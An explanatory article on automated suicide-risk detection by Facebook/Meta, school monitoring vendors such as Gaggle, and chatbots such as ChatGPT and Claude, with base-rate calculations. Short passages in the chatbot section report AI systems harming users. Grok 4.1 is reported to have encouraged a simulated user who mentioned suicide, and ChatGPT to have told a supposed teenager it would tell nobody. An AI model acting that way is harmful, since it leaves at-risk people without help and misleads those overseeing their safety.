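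### Setting the threshold for a team of reviewers

Facebook describes its threshold only as a "sufficiently high score", but it explains the main trade-off. Reviewers have to read every false flag, which delays help for people who need it. The invented example below shows how much a threshold can change reviewers' workload. It assumes that 100 of 1,000,000 daily posts express real suicidal thoughts and that each post takes one minute to read.

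| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | True flags | False flags | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 90% | 99% | 90 | 9,999 | 168 hours |
| Higher | 60% | 99.9% | 60 | 1,000 | 18 hours |

The lower threshold catches 30 more of the 100 posts, but reviewers can end up seeing fewer of them. Suppose three reviewers can read 1,440 posts in an eight-hour day. With the higher threshold, they read every flag, including all 60 true ones. With the lower one, they read only a seventh of the flags and, if they take them in random order, see about 13 true ones. Sorting the flags by score would avoid most of this loss, but the reviewers would still have to stop somewhere, and the score at which they stopped would be the effective threshold.

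### Thousands of referrals, but no outcomes

When reviewers thought an author was at risk, Facebook showed the person helpline numbers and suggested contacting a friend. In serious cases, staff could ask local authorities to make a wellness check, a visit to see whether someone is safe. Human judgement doesn't eliminate false flags either. The Ringer (2017) describes how, after a report by another user, police visited someone who had only posted song lyrics.

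Rosen counted over 100 wellness checks in one month of 2017 that began with posts the software had found. Card put the total at over 1,000 by September 2018. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) reports over 19,000 referrals to emergency services in 2025, or about 52 a day. That figure covers Instagram as well as Facebook and does not separate posts found by software from posts reported by users, so it can't show whether detection improved.

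The system's accuracy can't be calculated from these counts. That would require knowing how many posts the software flagged, how many of those the reviewers confirmed, how many visits found someone in danger and how many suicidal users the system missed. The company gives none of these figures in its 2017 and 2018 descriptions or in its 2026 announcement. On its current safety page, *Suicide prevention*, Meta credits wellness checks with saving lives. They very likely have saved some, but a rise in the number of checks doesn't show that more lives were saved, because the extra visits could all have been to people who were not in danger.

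### Should Facebook have treated it as research?

In February 2019 the biostatistician Ian Barnett and the psychiatrist John Torous criticised the system in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. According to CBS News, they wanted Facebook to meet the standards of clinical research, including review by outside experts and informed consent from the people whose data it collected. The London Economic reports that they also objected that outsiders did not know the credentials of the system's reviewers or what had happened after about 3,500 calls to emergency services. Torous had already called the system "black box medicine", as quoted by Advisory Board (2019).

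Facebook did not regard the work as research. In MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018), its head of safety, Antigone Davis, had responded to an earlier complaint about secrecy by arguing that too much detail could let people "play games with the system". She added that the company worked closely with experts in suicide prevention. Someone who feared a visit from the police could use a list of signals to avoid detection, which is a reason to keep the list private. But her argument is a poor reason to withhold the share of flags that reviewers rejected, since that figure would not help anyone evade detection.

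Other critics disagreed about what should be done. In *Why Less Suicide Prediction on Social Media Is More* (The Regulatory Review, 2019), the legal scholar Mason Marks argued that Facebook should do less of this scanning because the risks were high and the benefits unclear. His law article *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prevention* (2019) lists possible harms, including stigma, the transfer of sensitive data to advertisers and violent encounters with police. Toomey, in *On Social Suicide Prevention, Don't Let the Perfect be the Enemy*, called the case for regulating the system like medicine "misguided and alarmist". The director of the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline also praised Facebook's efforts, though Facebook had helped fund his organisation.

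Barnett and Torous call for both consent and outside review, which are easier to assess separately. Asking every user for consent would shrink the system's coverage, and people who hide their suicidal thoughts might be especially likely to refuse. Measuring results would not reduce coverage. Facebook could have compared users just above its threshold with those just below it, as VA researchers did for REACH VET. It would have needed records of attempts and deaths, which health authorities hold. Such a study would be a good use of the cooperation between public and private institutions on suicide prevention that Halsband (2022) recommends.

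### Why Facebook left out the European Union

When Rosen announced in November 2017 that the system would expand beyond the United States, he excluded the EU "at present" and gave no reason. The likely reason is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. New Atlas also links the exclusion to the GDPR.

Under the GDPR, an organisation generally needs a person's explicit consent to process health data, unless one of a few narrow exceptions applies. A suicide-risk score is plausibly health data, even if the post behind it never mentions health. The exception for vital interests applies only when the person is unable to consent, and most people writing posts are able to. Another exception covers information that people have clearly made public themselves, but many Facebook posts are visible only to friends, and someone who publishes a joke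 about homework has not obviously published anything about their mental health.

### What Meta runs now

Meta still uses machine learning to look for signs of suicide risk in posts and live videos on Facebook and Instagram. Staff review what it finds and may contact the emergency services. Meta's safety page refers to "many countries" without listing them, so it is unclear whether they now include EU countries.

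The main change in 2026 was that some flags began going to parents. Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026) describes alerts for parents who use Instagram's supervision tools. If a teenager tries several times within a short period to search for terms related to suicide or self-harm, Instagram blocks the searches and notifies the parent. The alerts began in four English-speaking countries, reached the EU in May and became available worldwide in August. Meta extended them to Facebook on 29 October, according to Bell's *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content* (2026). Unlike Radar, Meta tells both the teenager and the parent about the alerts in advance.

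In July, Meta added alerts to parents about teenagers' conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI. Software flags conversations that suggest a risk of suicide or self-harm, even subtly, and a person reviews each one before any alert goes out. Meta alerts the parent even when the teenager's intent is ambiguous. It is also building a way to contact emergency services about users of any age who appear to be at imminent risk.

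The base rate for these alerts is much higher than it was for Radar. SAMHSA's yearly rates for American teenagers are 10.3% for serious thoughts of suicide and 2.9% for attempts. If teenagers in each group were ten times as likely to trigger a search alert as those outside it, about 53% of alerts would concern someone who had had serious thoughts that year, and about 23% someone who had made an attempt. The real ratio could be far lower, since a pupil researching an essay might make the same searches. Meta acknowledges that it will sometimes alert parents without real cause, but its announcements give no estimate of how often and cite no study of what happened to the teenagers afterwards.

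## School accounts: software that reads students' writing

Many American schools monitor what students write, often without the students or their parents knowing, whereas Instagram tells teenagers in advance that it may alert their parents. The software scans essays, emails, chats and searches on school-provided accounts and laptops. Gaggle, one of the main vendors, covers about 6 million students in roughly 1,500 school districts, according to *Why does my boyfriend hit me?* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), an investigation by The Seattle Times and the Associated Press (AP).

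Schools can follow up on a flag better than Facebook can, because their staff know the student and can talk to them the same day. But schools can also punish the student, and some have a legal duty to call the police.

### How a sentence becomes an alert

Gaggle connects to a school's Google or Microsoft accounts and scans emails, documents, chats and images at all hours. Because it monitors the account, it also works on a student's own laptop or phone when they are logged in to their school account. In December 2023 the company added monitoring of web activity, including searches.

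*Beyond the Classroom* (Cai, 2026) describes an AI filter that checks content against a list of blocked words, including profanity and references to self-harm, violence, bullying and drugs. Human reviewers then look at what it flags. Gaggle sorts this content, from least to most severe, into "violations", "questionable content" and "possible student situations". The last category is for imminent threats, such as suicide or violence. In those cases Gaggle phones school officials, and if nobody answers, it may ask the police to check on the student. It sends schools written alerts about questionable content.

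Gaggle's *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025) gives the company's own totals for the 2024–25 school year. The last column is calculated from them.

| Stage | Number | Share of the stage above |
|---|---|---|
| Items the software scanned | 6.9 billion | |
| Items people reviewed | 8.7 million | 1 in 790 |
| Incidents Gaggle reported to districts | 482,203 | 1 in 18 |
| Incidents serious enough for a phone call | 26,855 | 1 in 18 |

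If each incident came from a single item, schools would have received about 18 times as many alerts without the reviewers. Cai reports that critics question how carefully these reviewers can work, since Gaggle expects them to process hundreds of incidents an hour. At 300 an hour, they would have 12 seconds for each, which may be enough to recognise a book report but not to read the conversation around a worrying message.

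*School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) compared the websites of 14 vendors. Twelve offered round-the-clock monitoring outside school, but only six mentioned human reviewers. GoGuardian's Beacon scans searches, email, social media and chatbot conversations on school devices. In a product sheet, GoGuardian (2021) offered human review of alerts about "active planning" as an optional service, so schools that did not take it had to sort these alerts themselves.

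Securly also covers social media and some personal accounts. It gives students individual "wellness" or "risk" scores, and if a student types something harassing, it prompts them to reconsider before sending it. O'Daffer and colleagues list Securly as having no human reviewers, but they wrongly list Gaggle the same way, so they may be wrong about Securly too.

### What Lawrence counted as a "nonissue"

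Vendors rarely publish how often their alerts are wrong, so the most useful figures come from schools' records. The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, started using Gaggle in November 2023. The software produced more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, according to an AP analysis of the district's data reported in *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025). School officials considered almost two-thirds of them nonissues, including over 200 that came from homework.

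"Nonissue" means the officials thought an alert gave them nothing to deal with. It does not establish how the student was feeling. If a suicidal student persuaded the principal that a message was only a song lyric, the alert would probably count as a nonissue.

The remaining third, about 400 alerts, would give Gaggle a PPV of roughly 33% for "something the school thought it should deal with", which could be bullying, drugs or a nude photo. This is not a PPV for suicide or violence. In Owasso, Oklahoma, for example, Gaggle sent close to 1,000 alerts in the 2023–24 school year, of which 281 concerned suicide and 168 harassment.

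To calculate a PPV for suicidal thoughts, Lawrence would have to ask every student who set off a suicide alert whether they had such thoughts, even if the alert looked silly. A PPV for violence is even harder to calculate, because nobody knows which students would have hurt someone if the school had not stepped in.

Lawrence officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Forty such threats would be about 3% of 1,200 alerts, though the officials may be counting threats over a longer period than the alerts cover. They also judged for themselves which threats were imminent.

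Gaggle's alerts can't show what it missed. Smith, in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit*, reports that student journalists at Lawrence High School found that Gaggle failed to detect test messages about self-harm. A handful of test messages is too small a sample to estimate sensitivity, but the failures are a reason not to be reassured when there is no alert.

### Essays, stories and one student in ten

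Between October 2023 and October 2024, Gaggle issued alerts about nearly 2,200 students in Vancouver, Washington, about 10% of the district's enrolment. At the Vancouver School of Arts and Academics, the share was about one in four. Across the district, Gaggle flagged over 1,000 documents for suicide and almost 800 for threats of violence.

A system can produce totals like these even if it makes very few mistakes per document. Gaggle's national figures work out to about 1,150 scanned items per student per year. Suppose the software sends a false alert for one harmless item in 10,000, a specificity of 99.99%. If the errors are independent, about 11% of students with nothing wrong would have at least one false alert in a year.

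The arts school's rate may be high because its students write more stories and poems, though Bryan and Lurye do not explain it. One student there had to see the principal after writing a short story with a mildly violent scene. Elsewhere in the district, Gaggle flagged an essay about the importance of consent. In Lawrence, it flagged a student because a friend's college essay the student was editing contained the words "mental health".

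Flags on fiction and literature can be accurate about the text but give the school almost no information about the student. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation, public records show that monitoring software flagged students for visiting websites with the text of *Romeo and Juliet* and the Book of Genesis. *Romeo and Juliet* contains two suicides, but students usually read it because a teacher assigned it. If students who are at risk and students who are not visit the page equally often, the flag has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's estimate of a student's risk.

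If a student had written the diary entry about the headphones for a creative writing class, a Gaggle reviewer might mistake it for a real goodbye. The teacher would recognise it as the farewell scene they had assigned, but the alert might go to an administrator unaware of the assignment.

Exempting homework would have removed about a sixth of the alerts in Lawrence, but students sometimes disclose real problems in their assignments. In Durham, North Carolina, a teacher promised a student confidentiality for an assignment related to mental health, and Gaggle then alerted school officials to something private the student had disclosed. According to a classmate, neither the teacher nor the students knew the school was testing the software. Durham stopped using Gaggle in 2023, after this case and a report that an alert about self-harm had revealed a student's sexuality or gender identity to an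 unsupportive family.

### How a joke led to an arrest

In August 2023 a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was chatting with friends through her school email account. They had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one of them asked what she was doing on Thursday, she replied with a joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle, the school's monitoring software, flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning.

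Lurye reports that, according to a lawsuit by the girl's parents, officers interrogated and strip-searched her and did not let her parents talk to her until the next day. She spent the night in a cell. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation. Her mother called the comments "wrong" and "stupid", but said the context showed they were not a threat.

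That year Tennessee had passed a law requiring schools to immediately report any threat of mass violence against a school to the police. Without such a law, a principal who receives an alert can read the earlier messages, talk to the student and phone her parents before deciding whether to involve the police. A duty to report immediately leaves little time for this.

It also changes the risks for school staff. An employee who waits to find out more about a message may have broken the law, even if the message turns out to be a joke. The safest choice is therefore to report even a message that is very unlikely to be serious, such as one that never mentions a school. As a result, staff may end up calling the police about any message that triggers a Gaggle alert. The legal duty depends on what the student wrote, but the police may respond as though the alert had predicted what the student would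 do.

These laws guard against the opposite mistake, dismissing a real threat as a joke. That risk is serious, and a school employee may be poorly placed to assess a threat alone. But a law could require an urgent assessment, including a conversation with the student, and still require a call to the police if the threat seemed credible or staff could not quickly rule it out.

Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said that the school had not used the software as intended, and that he wished it had treated the message as "a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment". But Gaggle sells its software to districts that must obey laws like Tennessee's, so reports to the police are a foreseeable result of its alerts about threats.

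Alerts about mental health can involve the police too. In Polk County, Florida, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, which led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. Florida law lets authorities require a mental health evaluation of someone who poses a risk to themselves or others. A hospitalisation shows that officials thought the danger was serious, but it doesn't confirm that they were right. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, says that many children remember these examinations as traumatic and unhelpful to their mental health care.

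### What school staff say they gain

Many people who receive the alerts want to keep them, even though they know some are false. A counsellor at a Vancouver high school said that an alert lets her "meet with a student I maybe haven't met before" and build a relationship, so for her even a false alert can lead to a useful conversation.

Another Vancouver counsellor gets three or four alerts a month, and the district contacts parents immediately in about half of those cases. "A lot of times, families don't know," the counsellor said. The counsellor called Gaggle good at catching suicide risk and self-harm, but added that students find ways around it once they know it flags them.

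Administrators also credit the software with preventing harm. *More Texas schools are investing in online student surveillance* (Texas Tribune, 2022) quotes a San Marcos official who said the software had stopped students from harming one another. He did not know how serious the harm would have been, but thought "the fact that we don't know is a good thing". In Lawrence, a school board member defended monitoring as a "trade for the greater good".

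One student in the Seattle area, who may have been a victim of trafficking, deliberately used Gaggle to communicate with school staff, knowing that a staff member was reading. The former superintendent called it "that student's way of asking for help". This is good evidence that the software can be a useful channel to staff, but because the student was writing to be read, it doesn't show that software can detect risk in writing that does not ask for help.

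Based on these accounts, monitoring has very likely helped some students. They aren't enough to estimate how many, partly because staff remember the student they reached and can't know what would have happened without the alert.

### Counting saved lives

Gaggle says that it helped save 1,088 students' lives in the 2024–25 school year. According to Education Week (2021), Gaggle said it based an earlier total of 1,408 on districts' reports, flagged content with a "clear and definitive" suicide plan, or both. Counting a plan as a life saved assumes that the student would otherwise have died, but about 5% of American teenagers make a suicide plan in a given year, and nearly all of them survive. A plan is still an emergency that deserves an immediate response.

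The total is also implausibly high. At the general US suicide rate of 13.7 per 100,000, about 820 of 6 million people would die by suicide in a year, and the rate among schoolchildren is lower. For the total to be right, Gaggle must have prevented more than 820 suicides.

In a press release, GoGuardian (2025) estimates that Beacon has "prevented" 18,623 students from physical harm since March 2020. According to a footnote, this is the number of at-risk students Beacon alerted schools about. The estimate therefore treats every alert as correct and every response as successful.

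The same press release credits Beacon with helping a district in Neosho, Missouri. Youth suicide rates there had been 30 times the national average, and the district then had no suicides in four years. It had also introduced community programmes to meet children's physical and emotional needs. Even without those programmes, the result would be hard to interpret, because a single district has so few suicides. A hypothetical district with 5,000 students and a suicide rate of 5 per 100,000 a year would average one death every four years, and would have a 37% chance of none in that time. A district that buys the software after an unusually bad period will probably have fewer deaths afterwards whether or not the software works.

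*A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends* (April 2025), the one larger evaluation so far, compared 65 US counties with sustained Beacon use to 1,236 control counties. The two groups had similar suicide rates before the pandemic. In 2021 and 2022, the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties, and the difference remained significant after adjustment for demographics and region.

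This is better evidence than a count of alerts, but it falls well short of showing that Beacon reduced suicides by a quarter. The study may not be independent, since GoGuardian (2025) says "We analyzed" when describing it on its website. Counties whose schools bought and kept Beacon may also have had more money or counsellors, or recovered differently from the pandemic.

The size of the effect is another reason for doubt, because county figures include young people whose schools did not use Beacon. If Beacon covered half of a county's young people, it would have had to cut suicides among them by about 53% to lower the county's rate by 26.4%. According to the abstract, the study supports only limited conclusions about cause.

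Independent researchers have so far confirmed much less. O'Daffer and colleagues established what companies say they monitor, but found a lack of research on whether monitoring helps students. A 2023 report by the research organisation RAND found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. Its researchers reviewed existing studies and interviewed dozens of school staff, parents and others. They warned in TIME that monitoring might create more problems than it solves. Neither project measured whether monitoring made students safer, so their findings don't show that it is useless.

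A better study could introduce the software in randomly chosen schools first and compare suicide attempts there with attempts in schools still waiting for it. Attempts are common enough among teenagers to make this feasible. Researchers would have to ask students in both groups about attempts in the same way, because staff at monitored schools will hear about more of them. Districts could start by tracking what happens to students after an alert about suicide risk, a simpler step that RAND recommends, according to K-12 Dive.

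Comparing the software with other ways of spending the money would also be useful. Vancouver's latest contract costs $328,036 for three school years, about the cost of one extra counsellor, according to Bryan and Lurye. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the RAND report, pointed out that more alerts will not improve suicide prevention if a school has too few counsellors to respond.

### Almost 3,500 exposed documents

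Gaggle saves a screenshot of whatever set off an alert. When reporters asked Vancouver's schools for records about the kind of content Gaggle flagged, officials accidentally gave them links to almost 3,500 student documents. The documents still had the students' names, and anyone with a link could open them without a password. Students had written about depression, suicide, addiction, bullying and eating disorders. At least six had written about being gay or transgender or about gender dysphoria, so the documents may have outed them to school officials.

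The district apologised, and Gaggle changed its system so that links to screenshots work without a login for only the first 72 hours. Gaggle says emergency contacts need this access because they often receive alerts on their phones late at night. That is a reasonable concern, but a forwarded link would still expose the student during that time. False flags create the same risk as correct ones, because Gaggle stores the screenshot before anyone at the school has decided whether it matters.

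### The lawsuit in Lawrence

In August 2025, nine current and former students sued the Lawrence school district in federal court. Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court* (2025) reports their claim that the district was carrying out "drag-net searches and seizures" of students' files without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing. They argue that this violates the First Amendment, which protects speech, and the Fourth, which prohibits unreasonable searches.

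Their complaint alleges that the system removed students' artwork and photographs after wrongly flagging them. It also alleges that Gaggle, which is meant to find students who do not ask for help, often intercepted messages in which students asked teachers, counsellors or parents for help.

Student journalists also objected that monitoring let administrators see their work before publication. The district agreed in April 2024 to exempt them, but the plaintiffs say it never did.

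The district denies violating anyone's right to free speech. According to the Lawrence Journal-World, it argues that the First Amendment did not protect the flagged material, because it could involve obscenity, child pornography, threats or criminal conduct. The district's own records weaken that argument, because officials considered almost two-thirds of the alerts nonissues. The district also says it needs monitoring software to comply with the federal Children's Internet Protection Act. Cai replies that the law aims to restrict harmful material and does not justify constant surveillance of students' behaviour.

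In autumn 2025 the district replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods, without announcing it. It then asked the court to dismiss the case because it no longer used Gaggle. Judge Kathryn Vratil refused in April 2026 because the district had not otherwise changed its practices, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*. She did remove the school board and individual administrators as defendants, and she dismissed the graduates' claims for an order against the monitoring because it no longer affects them.

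The students have already won a dispute over public records. Student journalists requested documents about the change of software, and the district took months to respond properly. Vratil found that the district had not acted in good faith, and in the summer of 2026 she ordered it to pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees (Schneider, 2026, *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*). The requests covered contracts, costs and internal communications, so the documents may contain little about how often the new software is wrong.

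The constitutional claims against the district are still undecided. The jury trial is scheduled for 4 January 2027, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students*.

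## ChatGPT and Claude: detecting suicide risk in conversations

Unlike school monitoring software, which reads what students write to each other and for their teachers, a chatbot reads what people write to it and replies. Someone who pastes the diary entry about the headphones into ChatGPT may only want the spelling checked, so the text may be no more a request for help than it was in the notebook. But ChatGPT can ask what is happening on Sunday, which Gaggle's software can't do.

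Companies began looking for such text only recently. In early 2025, investigators at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* in Khaleej Times.

### How many ChatGPT users write about suicide

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", and that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Comparing the two figures does not show how much implicit risk OpenAI finds, because the first is a share of users and covers only explicit signs, while the second is a share of messages and covers both kinds.

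ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applies the same rate to 900 million users and gets over 1.35 million. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods and users changed, so the rate may differ now.

Surveys offer only a loose check. About 1.8% of American adults make a suicide plan in a year. The yearly share of ChatGPT users who show signs of planning could range from 0.15%, if the same users show them every week, to 7.8%, if different users do each week. The survey figure falls within this range, but the range is so wide that almost any plausible figure would.

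OpenAI has revealed little about how it produces such numbers. The same announcement estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. According to Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), even the members of OpenAI's expert council on wellbeing do not know how the company arrived at that figure.

### Correcting a measured rate

OpenAI acknowledges the base-rate problem. In a footnote, it describes a trade-off between precision (PPV) and recall (sensitivity), and writes that "to get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives". It compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

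It is unclear from the footnote whether the 0.15% still includes those false positives. If it is the share of users whom the software flagged, and the software has a specificity of 99.9%, then about 0.1% of all users would be wrongly flagged, and about two-thirds of the flags would be false.

The general correction comes from writing out the two ways of getting a flag, as for the PPV:

measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

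Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. The next table applies it to a measured rate of 0.15%.

| Specificity | Share of flags that are false | True rate at 90% sensitivity | True rate at 50% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 7% | 0.16% | 0.28% |
| 99.95% | 33% | 0.11% | 0.20% |
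| 99.9% | 67% | 0.06% | 0.10% |
| 99.85% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

For 800 million users, these rates correspond to between about 2.2 million people and zero, although the specificity in the table varies by only 0.14 percentage points. If 0.15% is the raw rate, the specificity cannot be below 99.85%, because the false flags alone would exceed that rate.

OpenAI may well have corrected the figure already. People could measure the share of false flags by reading a random sample of flagged conversations. Missed cases are harder to find. If the software missed half of a group that makes up 0.15% of users, someone would have to read the conversations of 10,000 unflagged users to find seven or eight missed cases. Even then, the readers could confirm only what the conversations contain.

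At this scale, most flags would be false even with a specificity of 99%, which would be good for most medical tests. If 0.15% of 800 million users are real cases and the software catches 90% of them, it would make 1.08 million correct flags and about 8 million false ones a week, for a positive predictive value (PPV) of 12%. Reading each flagged conversation for one minute would take about 3,800 full-time reviewers.

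OpenAI's actual team appears to be far smaller than that. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that goes through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up.

### Carrying signs of risk from one chat to the next

A single message often contains too little evidence of suicide risk. OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken over a long conversation. ChatGPT might suggest a helpline when someone first mentioned suicide, but give an unsafe answer many messages later. It also sometimes failed to block harmful content because a classifier underestimated how serious the content was.

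OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a way to address risk that builds up over several conversations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of risk. The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

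Suppose a user pastes in the headphones entry on Thursday and asks on Friday how to close a bank account. If each message has a likelihood ratio of 5, either one alone raises the probability of suicidal planning from 0.15% to about 0.7%. If the messages are independent, the two together raise it to 3.6%, which is a good reason to ask a gentle question.

A move abroad would explain both giving things away and closing an account, so the messages are not independent evidence of suicide risk. The plane ticket would reveal the move, but a note limited to signs of risk might leave it out. A summary that records only worrying signs will overstate the person's risk.

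OpenAI tested the update on invented conversations meant to resemble high-risk situations, and measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe reply.

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |
| Several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

These gains are substantial, but OpenAI does not give the rates before and after. If the 50% gain is relative, ChatGPT previously gave the intended reply in at most two-thirds of the long suicide and self-harm scenarios, since no rate can exceed 100%. If the gain is in percentage points, the earlier rate was at most half. The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so ChatGPT would have done better in typical conversations.

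The gains also depend on what counts as a good reply, and experts often disagree about that. When clinicians rated replies for the October 2025 announcement, they agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, since two people who each approved 70% of replies at random would agree 58% of the time. The clinicians were judging ChatGPT's replies, so the figure doesn't measure how often they would agree on which users were at risk.

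The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. If the scale starts at 1, that accuracy score could mean that most summaries contain a small error, or that one in six is completely wrong and the rest are perfect. The second would be much worse, because an invented remark about suicide could affect later conversations without the user knowing why.

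To check for overreaction, OpenAI compared replies in everyday chats with and without the summaries. Quality was broadly the same, and users had no meaningful preference. This is reassuring for most people, but an average over everyday chats can hide a problem for the few who write about suicide for reasons other than being at risk, such as a nurse, a novelist or a grieving brother. A better test would measure how often the system writes safety summaries about people like them, and how ChatGPT responds to them afterwards.

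### Claude's banner and fiction

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, says a small AI classifier scans conversations on the Claude.ai website. The classifier is designed to flag both possible suicidal thoughts and fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm. A banner then offers the user a helpline, a chat with a trained professional or resources for their country. The company ThroughLine supplies these from a network covering more than 170 countries.

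Gaggle flags stories too, but it sends them to the school, whereas Claude's banner appears only to the person writing. The banner indicates only that a helpline might be useful, which is less than most flags imply. Someone who expresses their own despair through a character gets the helpline number without having to admit anything, and someone who is just writing a novel can ignore it. But a novelist who sees the banner in every chapter may also ignore it when they need help. Platformer notes more broadly that people can easily disregard messages about helplines.

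Treating worrying messages as fiction is more dangerous. Pulitzer Center reports a study by Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher at City University of New York, who simulated a user with worsening delusions. Grok 4.1, xAI's chatbot, often classified disturbing messages as role-play and never checked whether the user was serious. It encouraged the user when they mentioned suicide. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 became safer as the conversation grew more disturbing, which suggests a long context can help a chatbot recognise a crisis.

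Anthropic does not report the sensitivity or specificity of its classifier. Its published tests evaluated replies from Claude models that it has since replaced. Three of these models responded appropriately to 98.6 to 99.3% of single messages that involved clear risk, and refused at most 0.075% of harmless requests, such as questions about suicide prevention research. In longer conversations, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1.

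The refusal rate is very low, but it understates overreaction because a reply that answers a harmless question and adds an unnecessary helpline number does not count as a refusal. Anthropic also tested ambiguous messages, including indirect expressions of distress, but does not report those results separately. They would be the most useful results for judging how well Claude handles implicit risk.

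### Who finds out about a flag

A flag in a chatbot can lead to several different responses, and the main difference between them is who finds out.

| Response | Who finds out | What a false flag may do |
|---|---|---|
| Changed reply | Nobody, though the user may notice | Make an answer less useful |
| Helpline banner | The user | Annoy the user, or teach them to ignore banners |
| Parent alert | A linked parent | Expose a teenager's private writing and frighten the parent |
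| Trusted contact | Someone the user has chosen | Cause an awkward conversation |

Changing the chatbot's reply has little downside, so it makes sense even when a flag is probably false, but it leaves the user alone with the chatbot. PolitiFact reports on a 16-year-old who confided in ChatGPT and later died by suicide. In a court filing, OpenAI says that ChatGPT had directed the boy to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. That figure helps OpenAI's defence against a lawsuit from his family. If it is correct, ChatGPT detected the danger many times and kept suggesting that he tell someone, so a failure of detection alone doesn't explain what happened.

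A trusted contact could close that gap for adults. In August 2025 OpenAI was considering an opt-in feature that would let ChatGPT, in severe cases, contact someone the user had named. The feature was still in development in April 2026, according to OECD's *OpenAI Develops ChatGPT Feature to Alert Trusted Contacts During Mental Health Crises* (2026). By May, OpenAI listed connecting people with someone they trust as one of the ways its systems respond to distress.

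Unlike Samaritans Radar, this feature lets users decide who is alerted. It will probably reach fewer of the people who hide their suicidal thoughts, since users have to choose a contact in advance.

OpenAI's stated policy on involving the police differs from Meta's. In August 2025 it wrote that it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement", to respect users' privacy, although it may report imminent threats against other people. The number of users involved is another reason for restraint. Referring even 1% of 1.2 million users would send the police to 12,000 people a week, compared with about 365 a week for Meta in 2025, and many of those people would be in no immediate danger. But under this policy, an adult who lives alone and has named no contact may get only a reply and a phone number.

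### Two parent alerts in 450 prompts

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. A parent who links their account to their teenager's can receive notifications in "limited high-risk situations". In August 2026 the company launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of extra safeguards for users aged 13 to 17, and added notifications about eating disorders.

Researchers at Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested these safeguards before and after the launch by posing as teenagers in crisis. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which the nonprofit published in October 2026, reports that the researchers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts and received no parent alerts. Some of these conversations lasted up to an hour. Alerts arrived only for accounts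 that already had weeks of sensitive conversations.

Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that 450 test prompts to ChatGPT triggered two parent alerts, although child and adolescent psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource. One alert concerned suicide and self-harm, and the other disordered eating. Neither was repeated as the sensitive conversations continued. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said ChatGPT would tell the supposed teenager that it was not going to tell anybody.

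The figure of 2 in 251 does not measure the alerts' sensitivity. Several prompts may belong to one conversation, for which a single alert would be enough, and a message can warrant a helpline number without warranting a call to a parent. The result from the new accounts is stronger evidence, because if alerts worked half the time, the chance of getting none on 12 accounts would be about 1 in 4,000.

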